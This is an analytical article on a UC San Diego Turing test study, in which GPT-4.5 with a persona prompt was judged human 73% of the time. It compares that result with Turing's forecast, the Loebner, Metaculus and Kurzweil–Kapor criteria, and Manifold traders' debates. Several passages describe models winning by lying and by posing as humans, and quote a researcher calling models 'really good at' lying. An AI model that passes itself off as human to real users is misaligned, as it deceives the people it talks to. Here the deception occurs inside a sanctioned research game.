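Rapaport doubts that a Turing test could ever measure intelligence directly. He compares it to a television cooking contest, where the result depends on the judges' tastes as well as the food. A verdict in the test likewise reflects how a particular judge responded to what a machine wrote. He thinks this is still worth knowing, because people will treat a machine according to how intelligent it seems to them, and he considers that more important than whether it is "really" intelligent.

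Jones and Bergen similarly think the game now tests humanlikeness more than intelligence. In 1950 the two were easier to confuse, because a machine that couldn't discuss poetry or play chess would have given itself away at once. In UC San Diego's announcement, Bergen says the models won partly by making humanlike mistakes, which isn't the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind. In the paper, they still give the test some value as evidence of intelligence, alongside other kinds of evidence.

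That seems about right, and it makes the result rather weak support for the claim in *Nature*. In San Diego, GPT-4.5 was playing a teenager who didn't know much, and most interrogators asked about its day. The claim may well be true, but the evidence for it has to come mainly from tasks in which a model performs as well as it can.

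## How the result measured up to Metaculus and Manifold questions

GPT-4.5 clearly met Turing's forecast, though about 25 years late. Metaculus and Manifold users mostly had stricter tests in mind, with longer conversations or better-informed judges than in the San Diego study.

### Turing's 70% mark

San Diego interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt were right only 27% of the time, far below the 70% maximum in Turing's forecast. Against ELIZA they were right 77% of the time, which is above that maximum.

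GPT-4.5 without the persona is a closer case. Interrogators were right in 64.5% of those games overall, which meets the forecast. But the Prolific workers were right 58% of the time and the undergraduates 72%, so the model met the forecast only against the Prolific workers. LLaMa without the persona split the same way, at 53% and 74%. It is unclear which group should count as Turing's "average interrogator". The samples are also small. With only 65 games, the undergraduates' true accuracy against GPT-4.5 could have been anywhere from about 60% to 82%.

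The version with the persona prompt seems the right one to score, because Turing was predicting what people would be able to program computers to do, and writing such a prompt is one way to program a language model.

His mark is easy to reach, though. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, won 20 of its 73 games on Prolific and would have passed the mark with two more wins. GPT-4.5's result is impressive because it went so far beyond it.

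Turing was wrong about the date, even if we count Eugene Goostman, which fooled 10 of 30 judges in 2014. He also underestimated the storage needed, at least for this approach. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which also met the forecast, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the capacity he expected.

### The tests compared

The table sets the San Diego study beside Turing's forecast and the three tests that matter most for the forecasting questions.

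| Test | Length | Judges | Human opponents | Pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego study | 5 minutes for both witnesses together (15 in the later run) | Students and paid online workers | People from the same groups | Win rate not significantly below 50% | The researchers, by a rule they registered in advance |
| Turing's forecast | 5 minutes | "Average" | Not specified | Judges right no more than 70% of the time | Not specified |
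| Loebner silver medal | 25 minutes per round for both witnesses together | Four judges | Four people | Fool half the judges | The contest's organisers |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | At least 2 hours | Experts on AI and its failures | Experts on AI and its failures | Half the judges rate the machine more human than at least a fifth of the humans | Metaculus administrators |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours with each candidate | Three people chosen by a committee | Three people the judges don't know | Fool two of three judges, and rank at least level with two of three humans | The committee |

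### The silver Turing test on Metaculus

The question closest to the San Diego study is Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* A silver Turing test is a text-only test of the kind a program had to pass to win the Loebner Prize's silver medal. In December 2024, 791 forecasters gave a community forecast of 60%. The question was already closed to new predictions but not yet resolved, so the forecast can't reflect the GPT-4.5 result, which came out three months later. It isn't clear how Metaculus later resolved the question, or on what grounds.

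A linked Metaculus question, *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), was still open in November 2025. The estimate was 1.3 years from the passing of that test to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. That the question was open doesn't show whether Metaculus had accepted that a machine had passed the silver test, because it would stay open until AGI arrived even if Metaculus had.

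*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the traditional finals of the Loebner contest, which had four judges, four bots and four humans. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes. To win silver, a bot had to fool half the judges.

The post points out that even a perfect bot, which would fool each judge with a probability of one half, would sometimes lose by bad luck. It would fool at least two of the four judges in only 11 contests out of 16, or 69%. GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games in San Diego. If the judges are no better than the Prolific workers and decide independently, GPT-5 would win silver about 81% of the time at that rate, and ELIZA, at 17%, about 14% of the time. So a modern model's chances depend on whether Loebner judges would be harder to fool, not on the pass mark. The post says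 they would be much harder, because they were experts who could aim their questions at a bot's weak points.

Another question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), drew only five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous, probably because nobody awards the prize any more. GPT-4.5 can't have been the reason, since the listed date is 14 March 2025 and the San Diego preprint appeared later that month.

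### Weakly general AI and Mollick's claim

The silver test also forms part of a much more popular question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). To count, a single system has to do four things:

- reliably pass a silver Turing test
- do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam
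- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued on X that AI had met three of the four criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. He repeated the claim in March, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

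Those are three different models, but that's a small problem, since a newer model could presumably do the Winograd and SAT parts too. The Turing test is the weak point in his argument. Metaculus administrators had earlier noticed that Loebner judges asked chatbots Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the silver criterion means an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", rather than judges who know little or nothing about the field.

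The San Diego study doesn't fit the administrators' reading very well. Jones and Bergen didn't select interrogators for their knowledge of AI, and few interrogators tested the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning. Even the longer games were ten minutes shorter than a Loebner round. Mollick's claim is reasonable if "Loebner-equivalent" means a three-party chat in which the machine fools half the judges. The administrators' reading would also count against a YES on the "silver by 2026" question.

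The weakly general AI question was still open in mid-2026, when the median prediction of about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters was 3 September 2027. In October 2025 the median had been 17 October 2027. By Mollick's own count, the Atari game requirement was still unmet, so the question being open doesn't mean Metaculus had rejected the GPT-4.5 result.

### Two hours with experts

No five-minute study could settle another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means the machine talks with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means all the judges and human witnesses have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means everyone except the machine is honestly trying to make it lose.

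The voting rule is lenient. A machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five humans, that means at least half the judges must rank it above at least one of them. A perfect imitation would have a five-in-six chance of not being ranked last by a given judge. The threshold may have changed, since the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) puts it at a third of the humans in a definition of AGI that builds on a very similarly worded Metaculus question.

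GPT-4.5 arguably met the voting rule in either form. Each San Diego game had only one human witness, so beating a fifth or a third of the humans meant beating that person. The persona version won with 185 different judges, or 73% of those who faced it, well above half.

The study does not meet the other conditions. Five minutes and 15 minutes are both far short of the required two hours. Neither the interrogators nor the human witnesses had to be experts. The study was adversarial in that the humans were supposed to prove they were human, but an interrogator who spends the game on small talk is not doing everything possible to expose the machine.

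The question was still open in October 2025, seven months after the preprint. The median forecast among 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from November 2026 to October 2033.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet is on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, and the $20,000 stake will go to the winner's chosen charity.

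*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor each join a three-person committee or name someone to take their place, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three human opponents. Each judge interviews the computer and the three humans by text, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours across all judges. The humans and the computer may invent their life stories.

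To pass, the computer must fool at least two of the three judges when each says whether each candidate is human or machine. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans. A perfect imitation would meet this second condition only about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour, so the standard is harder than the one in the Metaculus question. The bet is easier in another way, because the rules don't require the judges to be AI experts, though Kapor's side would presumably want some.

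A session has at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. The committee would have to settle that, along with any deadlock among its members.

GPT-4.5's 73% can't be converted into a result under these rules, because the San Diego interrogators compared two witnesses and didn't give a separate verdict on each. A converted result wouldn't settle the bet anyway, because the committee has to run the test. Kurzweil can ask for a session before 2029 if he raises the money for it.

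Kurzweil has been strict about outside results before. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the test.

The two forecasting sites give different odds on who will win. On Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% for Kurzweil in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. Two Manifold markets stood at 52% and 55% in November 2025, as listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* The main one, with 985 traders, was still open and at 54% by June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which lists markets by the trader Daniel Reeves.

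Some Manifold traders argued that no company will train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil could lose even if AI becomes clever enough. This worry may explain part of the gap. The San Diego study weakens the argument, since ordinary commercial models played a human without any special training. Jones said in UC San Diego's announcement that the test is a game about lying and that "models seem to be really good at that." Lying to each of three judges for two hours would be harder, and Kurzweil would still need a model whose developer allowed it.

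### What Manifold traders made of the paper

Manifold's *AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test]* resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. Its draft criteria refer traders to a Metaculus question and the Kurzweil–Kapor rules for details. The wording is open to some dispute, because an AI could be *capable* of passing before anyone runs the test.

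A trader posted the San Diego paper there in early April 2025, within days of its release. Another replied that the games lasted only five minutes and the criteria required more than two hours, but still took the paper as strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would, and bet on 2025–2026. A third, who had tried the game online, complained that the participants weren't very smart and that this was "certainly not" a high-quality Turing test, but praised the paper itself. Someone else agreed that it was a useful data point from the easy end of the range. Nobody in the exchange argued that the market should resolve on it.

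They seem to have got this right. The paper's result doesn't meet the criteria, though it does make a pass in a longer test seem more likely, because a model that people could identify in five minutes would be unlikely to pass a two-hour test.

In early 2026 another trader sold all their shares in the market and called it "fundamentally flawed". The trader argued that the market could resolve years after AI was capable enough, because someone has to bother to run the test and leading companies restrain their models from passing as human.

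The market's headline "expected" year is a poor guide to what traders thought, because it is a mean and small bets on the 2040s can raise it a lot. It was 2032 in December 2025 and 2046 in May 2026, and two copies of the page saved on the same day in March 2026 showed 2036 and 2038. When it stood at 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier.

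The 2046 figure is especially hard to believe. In June 2026, traders on the Kurzweil–Kapor market gave a 54% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. At those odds, the mean could be no later than about 2039, even if all the remaining probability were on 2050. The two markets' criteria aren't identical, but they're close enough that 2046 seems more likely to come from thin trading or a calculation error than from a change in traders' views.

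No Manifold market seems to have resolved YES because of the San Diego study. Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*, a market on one of *Forbes*'s predictions for 2025, resolved NO that December, but it was about voice conversations, which the study didn't test.

### The market whose creator left

The paper also came up in a dispute over whether a Turing test should settle a question about AGI. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* loosely defined AGI as AI that can learn and apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, as a human can. The question's creator then deleted their account, leaving nobody to interpret the definition.

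Around mid-March 2025, Reeves proposed that this market and its sister markets for other years copy "AGI When?". He thought nothing short of true AGI was likely to pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test. He also disclosed that he was betting heavily on NO and so stood to gain from strict criteria.

Several traders objected. One argued that many humans would fail such a test if the judges seriously suspected them of being machines. Another pointed out that the big AI companies try to stop their models from deceiving people, so a test of deception would produce a result a year or two late. A third complaint was that the original description required AI to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", which a chat test hardly measures. Some traders preferred to cancel the markets, while others didn't want to lose profits they had already made.

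When someone posted the San Diego paper in the comments in early April, the market stood at 5%. Many traders rejected the Turing test as a measure of AGI, so we can't infer from that price how they rated GPT-4.5 as a Turing test contestant.

The moderators didn't adopt the Turing test in the end. On 2 November 2025, one of them edited Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, a sister market with the same criteria, to use Reeves's market "In what specific year will we hit AGI?" as its baseline. If Reeves's market resolves NO for a given year and every earlier year, the sister market for that year also resolves NO. If it resolves YES, the moderators will look at the details before deciding.
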